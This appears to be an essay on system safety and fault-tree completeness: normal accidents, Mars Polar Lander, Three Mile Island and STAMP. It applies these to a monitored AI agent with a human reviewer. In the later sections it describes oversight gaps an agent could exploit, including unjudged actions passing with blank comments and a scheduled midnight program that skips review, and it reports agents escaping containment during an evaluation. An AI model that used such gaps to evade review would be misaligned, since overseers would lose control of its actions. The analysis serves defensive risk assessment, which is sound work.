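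Cost was always a large part of the case against N-version programming, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce, and that people have started to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. The 27 programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment had different teachers and textbooks, a source of variety that 27 programs from one language model would lack. Kim and colleagues' evidence suggests that using a second model from another company may add less variety than one might expect.

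## Accidents caused by interactions between working parts

A plan can also fail when all its safeguards work. In an interaction failure, the way parts affect one another causes harm, even though each part meets its specification or goes wrong only trivially. Investigators may find no broken parts afterward, whereas they find several after a common-cause failure such as the fire at Browns Ferry.

Suppose the company gives its monitor two seconds to judge each of the agent's actions. If time runs out, the monitor passes the action to the reviewer with a blank comment field. The reviewer has instructions to look hardest at actions with comments. Both rules are sensible, but together they leave the reviewer unable to tell an action the monitor never finished judging from one it found harmless.

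The company's engineers measured the monitor's 5% miss rate only on actions it judged, and the reviewer's 5% miss rate in a trial where the monitor had judged every action. Suppose the monitor runs out of time on 2% of dangerous cases, at the same rate whether or not the test missed them, and the reviewer approves 80% of those. This route alone lets harm through in 5% × 2% × 80% = 0.08% of dangerous cases, more than six times the 0.0125% expected if the three safeguards failed independently.

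In general,

P(harm) = P(harm, and at least one part fails) + P(harm, and no part fails)

Making parts more reliable reduces only the first term, the risk from component failures. If every component's failure probability were zero, the whole risk would come from the second term, accidents caused by interactions between working parts, and the component probabilities contain no information about that term.

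### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as it came down near the planet's south pole. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board, whose findings appeared in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The board traced the probable cause to this sequence:

1. At about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, its three legs sprang out. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground.
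2. The jolt made the sensors give a false touchdown signal, which in tests typically lasted between 5 and 33 thousandths of a second.
3. The software was already reading the sensors 100 times a second. After two touchdown readings in a row from one leg, it recorded that the leg had landed.
4. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software became free to shut down the engines. It first checked for sensors that were stuck on, so that it could ignore them. The false signal had died away, so the sensors passed.
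5. Nothing had cleared the record from step 3. The software treated it as a landing and shut down the engines, and the lander hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

The engineers had good reasons for each part of this design. The engines had to stop within a twentieth of a second of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The engineers had the computer read the sensors early to keep its workload steady, because sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions. The check at 40 metres guarded against broken sensors.

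Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) say in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the legs, the software and the engines all performed as specified. But the spacecraft's requirements forbade any use of the touchdown data until shortly before landing, and JPL found that engineers had left this clause out of the software's own specification. So the software met its own specification but violated the spacecraft's. Testimony to Congress, which SpaceNews published as *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, described the software as "not properly implemented".

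Whether this counts as a component failure therefore depends on which document one uses as the standard. Either way, the component's estimated failure probability would not have included it, because the engineers tested the software against the specification that lacked the clause.

The engineers came close to finding the fault several times. A leg test in June 1997 produced the false signal, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the review of the landing code two weeks later. In June 1998, a team deployed the legs with the landing software running, but technicians had wired the sensors wrongly because of a mistake in a drawing. They corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but did not deploy the legs again. The software also passed a test that simulated a sensor that was permanently on, which gave the engineers some confidence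 in it.

After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft in September 1999, more than 50 senior JPL experts drew up a fault tree for the upcoming landing that included this failure mode, a premature touchdown signal. They had no concerns after the contractor, Lockheed Martin, described the software and its testing. The fault was discovered when an engineer testing the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines later shut down too soon.

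The board had little doubt about its explanation but could not prove it, because the lander sent no data during its descent. When the next lander's legs were later deployed twice at Martian temperatures, at least one leg each time gave a signal long enough to stop the engines. Harwood, reporting for CBS News, quoted an official as saying, "had everything else worked perfectly, this one would have gotten us." The chance of losing the lander was close to one even with every part working.

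### Three Mile Island

Unlike Mars Polar Lander, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had several broken parts when it overheated on 28 March 1979, but the faults were ordinary. The pumps that sent water to carry away the reactor's heat stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left valves closed after maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and after about four seconds a relief valve opened, as it should have. The reactor shut itself down a few seconds later. At about 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open.

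In the control room, the light for that valve went out, and the operators concluded that the valve was shut. The light correctly showed that the control system was no longer sending power to open the valve, but no instrument showed the valve's position directly. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

Emergency pumps came on automatically to replace the water. But the operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the circuit's pressure, and that level was rising. Steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water into the tank while the core was losing water. The operators had no gauge for the water in the core, and they had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely. So they cut back the emergency pumps, and about half the core melted.

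A stuck valve by itself is a minor problem, because operators can close another valve behind it. An analyst estimating how often trained operators turn down emergency cooling during a leak would reasonably have given a very low figure. But given the light and the water level these operators saw, turning it down was the natural thing to do. The relevant probability was conditional on what the other parts were doing, so nobody could have obtained it by studying operators or valves separately.

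The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the accident was "incomprehensible" to the people in it, and that the experts who quickly arrived didn't understand it soon enough either. But his history includes two engineers who understood it beforehand. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The plant was running at only about 9% of capacity, and they found the open valve before it could do any damage. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, investigated and urged the company to warn other plants, but his memo passed between departments for more than a year. Separately, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority described almost exactly the sequence that later occurred, and Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to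 reply that it had already considered the matter.

The two engineers had predicted the right danger and explained it, but the organisations that needed their warnings did not recognise how important they were. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was then receiving about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year and had no reasonable system for analysing them. Perrow saw the warnings as signals that stand out only in retrospect, which gives the engineers too little credit. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adds that the plant's staff had handled minor anomalies for years with improvised workarounds, often without reporting them.

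### A safety device that blocked the coolant

A part added for safety damaged the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. The reactor's designers worried that if the fuel melted, it might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. They installed a cone there to spread out any molten fuel, and late in the project they covered the cone with sheets of zirconium. On 5 October 1966, a sheet that had come loose blocked the flow of liquid sodium coolant to part of the core, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. Nobody was injured, but investigators took more than a year to identify the sheet, which did not appear on the drawings they were using.

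An analyst estimating the zirconium lining's failure probability would have asked how likely it was to protect the cone during a meltdown. The lining never had to do that job, but it mattered because of an unintended effect on the coolant. Any safeguard has such side effects, so a list of the ways it can fail at its own task leaves out the harm it can do to the rest of the system.

### Why Perrow thought some accidents inevitable

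Perrow developed these observations into a general theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He used the terms "system accident" and "normal accident" for an accident that arises when several failures interact in an unanticipated way. By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from the nature of the system, not that they are frequent.

His theory rests on two properties. Interactions are linear when parts affect one another in a planned and visible order. If one station on an assembly line stops, unfinished goods pile up in front of it, and everybody can see why. Interactions are complex when they follow unplanned or hidden routes, for instance because one part serves two purposes or because operators must infer what is happening from indirect readings.

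The other property is coupling, which concerns how much slack there is. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a review on an American patient-safety site, describes tightly coupled processes as ones that, once begun, must finish within a certain time. Tight coupling also tends to mean a fixed order of steps and few substitutes if something runs out. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order or improvise. Perrow placed whole industries on a chart with these two dimensions:

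| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear interactions** | most manufacturing | dams |
| **Complex interactions** | universities | nuclear plants, aircraft, space missions |

Charles Perrow expected system accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Parts and people inevitably fail now and then. In a complex system, some combination of small failures will eventually interact in a way that nobody planned for, and operators will at first mistake it for something familiar. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before they can work out what is happening. Adding safety devices adds parts and connections, which creates more possible interactions.

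Perrow also did not think better management could solve the problem. A system with complex interactions needs people on the spot who are free to improvise. If it is also tightly coupled, it needs strict central control, and he thought no organisation could fully provide both. He saw a similar dilemma in sharing warnings. Each nuclear plant was tightly coupled, but the industry was loosely coupled, which is why news from Ohio did not reach Pennsylvania. Connecting every plant and agency would have overwhelmed them all with signals.

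Even if the argument that accidents are inevitable is right, it doesn't give an accident rate. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, report an objection by Shrivastava and colleagues that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the accident takes longer to arrive than the system will exist. For example, a plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year will certainly have one if it runs forever, but the chance over 40 years is 0.4%.

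Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power before Three Mile Island, and in 1981 he expected about sixteen more within five years. No American power reactor has had a core meltdown since then, but "near accident" is vague enough that one could argue for almost any assessment of his forecast.

### How many combinations there are

Some of the difficulty is simple arithmetic. Twenty parts form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The number of combinations of two or more is

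2²⁰ − 20 − 1 = 1,048,555

An analyst who spent ten minutes on each pair of parts in a 20-part system would finish in four working days. The triples would take about five weeks, and all the combinations about 87 years. Adding one more part would roughly double the total. These figures ignore order and timing, which mattered on Mars Polar Lander because the check for stuck sensors came after the false signal had ended.

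The count exaggerates the problem, because most parts cannot affect most others. Suppose a designer divides the twenty parts into four groups of five and makes sure that parts interact only within their group. Each group has 26 combinations, which makes 104 to examine. If the groups can also affect one another, but only as whole units, that adds 11 more. This reduces the number of combinations from about a million to 115 without removing any parts. The reduction holds only if the groups are actually separate, and at Fermi 1 a loose sheet of metal linked parts that were separate only in the design.

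Experts can also fail to predict an accident because they misjudge a combination they have already identified, not because there are too many to check. JPL's experts had listed the interaction between the legs and the software on Mars Polar Lander, but they misjudged it because they relied on a description of the software that didn't match what it did. Even with a complete list, someone would still have to judge each combination correctly.

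### Organisations with few accidents

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations seemed to run dangerous and complicated operations for years with hardly any serious accidents. The group studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which it called high-reliability organisations.

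They found deep technical knowledge, constant training, a high priority on safety, people who looked for small problems, and much deliberate duplication. On a carrier, at least three people, supervised by an officer, shared control over the setting of the cables that catch landing aircraft. Even the most junior sailor could abort a landing. This was also an answer to Perrow's dilemma about control, since a shared culture and common goals can keep an organisation together while people on the spot make the urgent decisions.

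Leveson and colleagues doubt that these findings apply elsewhere. The original researchers chose organisations that already had good safety records, so they could not tell whether the practices had produced those records. The carriers were operating in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. Their technology had changed slowly over decades, and safety was either the organisation's purpose or easy to reconcile with it. Few companies that compete on new products operate under these conditions.

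Junior sailors could also safely be given this power because they could only stop a landing, not order one, and stopping was nearly always the safe choice on a carrier with little traffic around it. Stopping a landing may not be safe at a busy airport. Leveson and colleagues mention pilots who broke off a landing for good reasons and nearly hit an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, defended Perrow using the example of American nuclear weapons, whose excellent safety record should have favoured the Berkeley group. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he documented a long series of near misses behind that record. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off the sabotage alarm, which was linked to other bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring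 set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

Sagan later set out three ways backups can make a system less safe. They add complexity, tempt people to leave the work to somebody else, and encourage managers to run the system harder. The launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* is an example of the third. Leveson and colleagues point out that having a second seal in the booster's joint had helped persuade managers that they could launch in the cold.

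Perrow replied that the Berkeley group had mostly studied systems outside the dangerous corner of his chart. He also came to regard *Challenger*, Bhopal and Chernobyl as failures by managers who had not tried very hard rather than as system accidents, because his claim was that accidents would happen even where everybody did try. That makes the theory difficult to refute. A disaster with an ordinary explanation doesn't count against it, and neither does a long safe record, since the accident may not have happened yet. Leveson and colleagues observe that Sagan's near misses could be evidence either of how lucky the United States was or of how well its defences worked.

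### Accidents as a loss of control

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 student programs together with John Knight, thinks both camps confuse reliability with safety because they treat accidents as the result of failures. A reliable part does what its specification requires, while a safe system avoids unacceptable losses. A system can be unsafe even if its calculated reliability is high. Leveson and colleagues note that reactors of the Chernobyl design have a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years. A system can also be safe but unreliable, like a chemical plant that never starts up.

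Her alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). According to the engineering trade magazine Control, she urges industry to treat safety as a control problem instead of a failure problem. In STAMP, a system is safe as long as its behaviour stays within certain constraints, and an accident happens when nothing adequately enforces one of them. Each constraint needs a controller, which could be a program, an operator, a manager or a regulator. The controller uses a model of the process it controls to decide how to act, and it needs feedback to keep that model accurate.

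For Mars Polar Lander, the constraint was that the engines had to keep running until the lander was on the ground. The software was the controller, and its model of the situation was wrong from the moment the legs sprang out. At Three Mile Island, the constraint was that water had to keep covering the core. The operators could enforce it, but their feedback came from a light that showed a command instead of its result. For the company's agent, one constraint would be that no action with large consequences takes effect until somebody has actually judged it. The blank comment field violates that constraint.

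STAMP describes all these cases well, and it directs attention to connections that a list of part failures leaves out. But after an accident, analysts can always name a constraint that nothing enforced, so describing past accidents well is weak evidence for the theory. A harder test is whether analysts who use STAMP find the missing constraint before an accident, which depends on STPA, the procedure Leveson built on it. STAMP also provides no probabilities, so a company that wants to know how often its plan will fail needs another method.

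Leveson and her colleagues also dispute Perrow's pessimism. They agree with him that complexity and coupling make accidents more likely, and that backups are of limited use. But they consider backups among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove the hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. Nuclear reactors, for example, can be designed with different levels of complexity.

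### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling beforehand?

Perrow's theory is useful for prediction only if someone can classify a system before it has an accident. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have worked backwards. If few accidents came from air traffic control, he might have concluded that it could not be very complex or tightly coupled, and then looked for evidence.

Leveson and colleagues find that Perrow's chart doesn't match the accident record. Nuclear weapons and commercial aircraft sit in the dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and airliners crash very rarely. Mining has a much worse record than its position on the chart implies. They also cite refineries and chemical plants as dangerous kinds of manufacturing, which is less fair, since Perrow put chemical plants in the same corner as reactors. Part of the problem is that the chart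 compares likelihoods without specifying what they are likelihoods of. A bakery, for example, can have very complex processes but can't explode like a refinery.

One proposal is to classify individual designs by their engineering features. Air traffic control, for example, is loosely coupled because its designers divided the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and kept enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. An inspector could check those features before an accident happens.

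Coupling seems easier to measure, at least for a known hazard. One can compare the time between the first sign of trouble and irreversible harm with the time people need to notice, understand and act. Mars Polar Lander had about two seconds between engine shutdown and impact, so nobody on Earth could have helped. The operators at Three Mile Island had well over an hour before the core was seriously damaged, which was plenty of time to close a valve but not enough to realize they needed to. The time people need therefore depends on how complex the situation is, and neither time is known for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

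Complexity is hard to measure. An analyst can count the connections on a system diagram, but the dangerous ones are often missing from it, so the count is only a lower bound. Frederick Wolf applied a similar measure to American oil refineries in 2001 and reported more accidental releases at the more complex ones. But complex refineries also tend to have more equipment that can leak, so it is difficult to tell whether interactions caused the additional releases. At best, such measures could help a company choose the less accident-prone of two designs, but not predict which interaction will cause an accident.

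### Where AI agents fit the theory

Several writers have applied these ideas to AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) separates risks that develop along linear causal pathways from those that arise through feedback loops and unforeseen interactions. It recommends traditional risk management for linear risks and methods such as Leveson's for the others. This division is reasonable, but a company would have to know which kind of risk it faced before choosing a method. It could misjudge this, as the engineers on Mars Polar Lander did when they thought they were dealing with a simple switch.

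*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety to argue that many approaches to AI safety improve how well a system functions rather than how safe it is. For instance, a monitor that makes fewer mistakes would not make the example with the blank comment field any less dangerous. Williams and Yampolskiy apply the lesson of Three Mile Island to tools that explain an AI system's behaviour. A misleading explanation can leave the operator worse off than a tool that only reports a malfunction.

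*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) usefully warns that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires describing the relevant interactions. Calling AI "complex and tightly coupled" doesn't describe them. We can at least begin to do so for the company's agent.

The interactions in an AI control strategy are complex in Perrow's sense. A language model can read almost any text and may act on what it reads, so any file, log or message that two models share is a possible connection between them, even if no diagram shows it. The people in charge have to infer the agent's reasoning from what it writes and does, much as the reactor operators had to infer the water level. The complexity is also organizational. Barkett and colleagues argue that safety teams, product teams and leaders at AI companies work with different information and incentives, so a finding may never reach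 the person deciding on a release, just as the memo at Babcock & Wilcox never reached the people who needed it.

The comparison with a reactor is weakest on coupling. An agent can take hundreds of actions while a reviewer reads one, which leaves very little slack. But a company can usually pause an agent, which then does nothing further, whereas a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown and no operator can make it stop. The company can also delay risky actions, try them in a copy of the system first, or keep backups to restore what the agent changed. Each of these measures loosens the coupling but slows the work somewhat. They work less well when an action is irreversible, such as sending out confidential data, or when other people's work depends on the agent so heavily that stopping it is also dangerous. A reviewer's power to refuse an action therefore resembles the junior sailor's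 only when refusing leads to a safe state.

Companies can also test software in ways that were impractical in Perrow's industries. They can run the agent, the monitor and the reviewer's screen together thousands of times and vary the timing of each, whereas a nuclear plant cannot cause repeated meltdowns to see how operators respond. The software trials would probably expose the blank comment field within a day, provided that they included some slow judgements.

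AI agents pursue goals, unlike the relief valve and the zirconium sheet in Perrow's accidents. In a July 2026 incident that Barkett and colleagues cite, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and compromised another company's systems. When an agent searches for a way past its safeguards, otherwise rare combinations of circumstances may occur more often, and a theory that treats accidents as unlucky coincidences will underestimate how often these combinations occur.

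## Failure modes missing from the analysis

The fault tree for the company's agent includes actions that never reach the monitor (M1) but omits actions that never reach the reviewer. Suppose the agent writes a small program and sets the server to run it at midnight. Saving a file has no large consequences, so nobody asks the reviewer about it. At midnight the server runs the program as a routine job, and the program causes harm without the reviewer having approved anything.

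None of the tree's eight minimal cut sets covers this route. The risk calculated from the tree is 0.0125% of dangerous cases if the safeguards fail independently. If the missing route lets harm through in another 0.1%, the true risk is about 0.1125%, nine times as high. Making each safeguard ten times as reliable against the failures on the tree would then cut the calculated risk by a factor of 1,000, but the true risk by only about 11%.

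Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about whether an analysis has left out failure modes that matter. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, define it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as uncertainty from contributors to risk that the model doesn't account for. They keep it apart from parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers that go into the model, such as the monitor's 5%. The total risk has two parts:

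P(harm) = P(harm by a listed route) + P(harm by unlisted routes only)

A fault tree gives only the probability of failure through the modes it includes. Missing modes can't lower the total probability of failure, so even a perfect calculation gives only a lower bound, and it doesn't show how far the true value is above that bound. Better data on the monitor would make the estimate for the included modes more precise, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the missing ones.

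### Unimagined, omitted or dismissed

Sometimes a failure mode is missing because nobody imagined it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, which failed on several early flights because its designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

In other cases analysts know about a failure mode but leave it out, perhaps because they lack the time or because nobody has a method for analysing it. Drouin and colleagues mention nuclear plants that have no analysis of earthquakes or of accidents during shutdown. Analysts also typically leave out the effects of ageing equipment and of how the organisation works, because they don't agree on how to model them. They can include a warning about a known omission in the final report, and can often estimate an upper limit on its risk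 by assuming the worst. Drouin and colleagues point out that this is impossible for gaps nobody knows about, so they rely on safety margins for those.

Analysts can also list a failure mode and then dismiss it as negligible, as JPL's experts did with the premature touchdown signal on Mars Polar Lander. They have to dismiss some events, because a tree that kept every conceivable one would be useless. But someone has to check the reasons for each dismissal and the total risk of everything dismissed, because thousands of negligible risks may add up to a significant one.

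Which of these descriptions fits depends on whose knowledge one counts. The operators at Three Mile Island had never imagined their accident, but the two engineers who gave warning of it had. A team that reads other people's memos can recover failure modes of this sort, but no amount of reading will turn up one that is in nobody's memo. (A tree can also list every relevant event and still mislead, if it rests on a false premise about how the system works.)

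### The car that fails to start

An analyst who worries about missing failure modes could add a branch called "all other problems" and ask an expert how likely it is. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested how well people estimate the likelihood of such a branch.

Their tree for the event "a car fails to start" had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The researchers asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car wouldn't start, and to divide the 100 delays among the branches. They mentioned in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

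One group saw the full tree. For two other groups, the researchers had removed three of the six named branches without saying so. Taking a branch off the page doesn't stop its causes from disabling cars, so people who saw a shortened tree should have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". This is what they did instead, together with the results for professional mechanics:

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
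|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | none | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | none | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The branches missing from the first shortened tree had accounted for 39 percentage points, but "all other problems" gained about 6. Most of the rest went to the branches people could still see, such as the battery, whose share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a tree with half its branches missing also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason.

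The mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students who saw the same shortened tree moved 16%. Slovic and colleagues are therefore slightly harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. But there were only 29 mechanics, and they still assigned most of the missing share to the wrong branches.

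The experiment measured the consistency of people's estimates, not their accuracy, because the shares in the last column are estimates from other people who saw the full tree rather than counts of why cars actually fail to start. It also concerned a familiar problem whose causes most drivers could list if pressed. There is no obvious reason why people should do better with rare disasters in a two-year-old system.

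*Fault Trees* found that splitting one branch of a tree into two made people think its causes were more important, though adding detail had only small effects. So if the company's engineers draw six branches for the monitor they built and one for the human reviewer, they will probably worry too much about the monitor.

### Why the missing causes don't come to mind

Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found the same underestimation among hospitality managers in 1988. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, then tested three explanations for it:

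- Availability. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the words "all other problems" bring few examples to mind.
- Ambiguity. People can't tell where a cause belongs. Someone who thinks of a corroded cable might count it under the battery when the branch it came from has gone.
- Credibility. People assume that whoever drew the tree would have included everything important, so whatever is left over must be minor.

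Russo and Kolzow tested the third explanation by varying how credible the tree's source seemed, and could trace none of the effect to credibility. If credibility had been the cause, people in the experiments would have been sensibly trusting researchers who were deceiving them, and analysts drawing their own trees would be safe from the effect. Russo and Kolzow concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity adds to the problem wherever the tree's designers can't eliminate it.

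In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but even they adjusted too little for the missing branches.

In a further experiment in the same paper, people who had just listed many additional causes gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had listed only a few, though one would expect the opposite. Listing many causes is hard, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many left to find. Those who knew less about the subject relied on how easy the recall felt, while those who knew more relied on what they had recalled. A company that asks its general staff to brainstorm thirty ways the agent might cause harm could get a useful list, but writing it could make the staff feel safer. It would be wise to have somebody else estimate what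 is still missing.

An ordinary fault tree has no branch for all other problems, so it effectively assigns them a probability of zero, which is a worse estimate than any group made in these experiments.

### What the *Reactor Safety Study* left out

The *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melt at roughly one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed seven people to review the study, chosen for their wide range of views on nuclear safety. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) endorsed the study's methods and recommended that the Commission use them more. The reviewers couldn't say whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it had understated its margins of error. They thought its allowance for a factor of five in either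 direction was too small, though they had no time to produce a better figure.

No such analysis covers every possible accident sequence, and nobody claims otherwise, so they asked whether the study had missed anything significant, meaning anything that would at least double the total risk. An analyst can't prove mathematically that a tree is complete, but might still show with reasonable assurance that whatever is missing adds little risk.

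In their review, Lewis and colleagues found several places where the study had not shown that the failures it left out were negligible. They were not convinced by its judgment that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed negligibly to the total risk. A fire had broken out at Browns Ferry while the study was still in preparation. The study had also left out many improbable sequences because they added up to little. The reviewers had no reason to doubt this but had not checked it. If there were 10,000 such sequences, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per year, together they would add a fifth to the study's estimate of the yearly probability of a core melt.

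The study had also examined only two reactors closely and extended its results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated chance of a particular kind of meltdown by a factor of ten. Many other reactors lacked this device in 1975, and some still lacked it in 1978. A failure mode that analysts could reasonably have treated as minor at one plant might therefore have been important at another.

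The group disagreed about how much the study could have missed. In the three years since it appeared, nobody had shown that any new sequence would double or triple the risk. Some members argued that reactors had by then run for several hundred reactor-years, long enough for forerunners of unlisted accidents to start appearing. Nobody had recognised any, except possibly Browns Ferry. These members concluded that unlisted sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever justify high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by experience.

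The operating record alone could not rule out a meltdown rate much higher than the study's estimate. If the true rate had been one in 1,000 per reactor-year, twenty times the study's figure, the chance of seeing no meltdown in 400 reactor-years would still have been about 67%. The optimists were therefore relying on the absence of forerunners to a meltdown, which is good evidence only if people recognise forerunners when they occur. One such forerunner, the open-valve incident at Davis-Besse, had occurred a year before the reviewers reported.

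The *Reactor Safety Study* had concluded that small coolant leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human errors contributed substantially to the risk. Its reviewers had complained that the regulator's research and rules did not reflect this. The accident at Three Mile Island, six months after the reviewers' report, combined all three of these causes. The study had identified the right kind of accident, and the larger failure was that too few people acted on its findings.

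If whole systems fail often enough to measure a failure rate, a much simpler way to check a list of failure modes is to compare that rate with the failure probability the list implies. Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir is first filled, and that engineers typically didn't calculate failure probabilities for new dams. That rate includes failures from causes nobody had thought of beforehand. If an engineer's fault tree gave a new dam a failure probability of one in 3,000, either the dam would have to be far safer than most, or the tree would be missing about nine tenths of the risk. Neither reactors nor AI agents have a record of catastrophes long enough for this comparison.

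### Estimating how much a list has missed

Two teams that list failure modes separately can estimate how many they have both missed by comparing their lists. Suppose the first team lists 40 failure modes, the second lists 30, and 15 appear on both lists. The first team has found half of what the second team found. If it has also found half of all the failure modes, there are about 80 in total. The two lists together contain 55, so about 25 are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

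The method assumes that the failure modes one team finds are no easier than average for the other team to find. Knight and Leveson's experiment with student programmers shows how wrong that assumption can be. Close agreement between two teams about the failure modes may just mean that both missed the same ones. Suppose there are 200 failure modes. Both teams find the 20 obvious ones, and each finds a random tenth of the 180 obscure ones. Each list then has 38 entries, of which about 22 are on both, and the calculation gives a total of about 66. The teams would believe that together they had found more than 80% of the failure modes, when they had found 27%.

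A company that keeps a record of incidents can use a different method, which Alan Turing devised during the Second World War and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. If a record contains N incidents, and n₁ of them are of a kind that has occurred exactly once, then

P(the next incident is of a new kind) ≈ n₁ / N

If a record contains 40 incidents and 12 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly 12/40, or 30%. This estimate comes from picking one incident from the record at random and treating it as the latest. It would have been of a new kind if none of the other 39 was of the same kind, which is true for 12 of the 40.

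A record of known failures can help estimate how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind, but not what it will be or whether it will be a nuisance or a disaster. The estimate is also rough for a record this short. If five kinds of incident had occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation would give a range of about 9% to 51%. The estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts its incidents. If it files everything under "monitor error" or "reviewer error", it will hardly ever record a new kind of failure.

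The biggest difficulty for AI is that the Good–Turing estimate assumes a stable process, in which the next incident comes from the same source as the last forty. Suppose the company gives its agent a new model and access to email, and half of all incidents now come from abilities that the old agent lacked. Those incidents are all new, so the chance that the next one is new rises to

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 100% = 65%

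and nothing in the old record would have warned the company of this.

Repairs also make the estimate less accurate. If the company fixed every kind of failure on its record, incidents would fall to about 30% of their former rate, but each remaining incident would be of a new kind and would surprise the staff.

### Whether anyone can list the failure modes of frontier AI

Jackson and colleagues think risk is fundamentally harder to assess for AI than for nuclear power and aerospace, the industries that developed probabilistic risk assessment. They write that analysts can clearly specify and bound the failure modes in those industries, but not in frontier AI systems (the most capable ones at any time), because these systems have general-purpose abilities and work in open-ended environments. A language model's mistakes can also look like correct answers, and nobody can easily follow how it reached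 them. Jackson and colleagues start their research agenda from this contrast and do not try to measure it.

The contrast overstates how well analysts can bound the failure modes of nuclear and aerospace systems. The failures involving the cone at Fermi 1, the cables at Browns Ferry and the number that grew too large on Ariane 5 all occurred in systems whose failure modes analysts could supposedly bound. Drouin and colleagues, writing more than forty years after the *Reactor Safety Study*, still allow for failure mechanisms that nobody has recognised.

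Reactors and AI agents still differ, mainly in how one can search for missing failure modes. A reactor core melts only if it produces more heat than the coolant carries away. Any cause of a meltdown has to bring about that condition, so an engineer can work backwards from it and cover many causes that nobody has named. Serious harm by an AI agent could be a leaked database, a fraudulent payment or a subtle fault in somebody else's software, and these have no physical condition in common to work backwards from. But the range of possible harms depends partly on the company, because an agent that can only read one table and fill in one form has far fewer ways to do harm than an agent with a browser and a company credit card.

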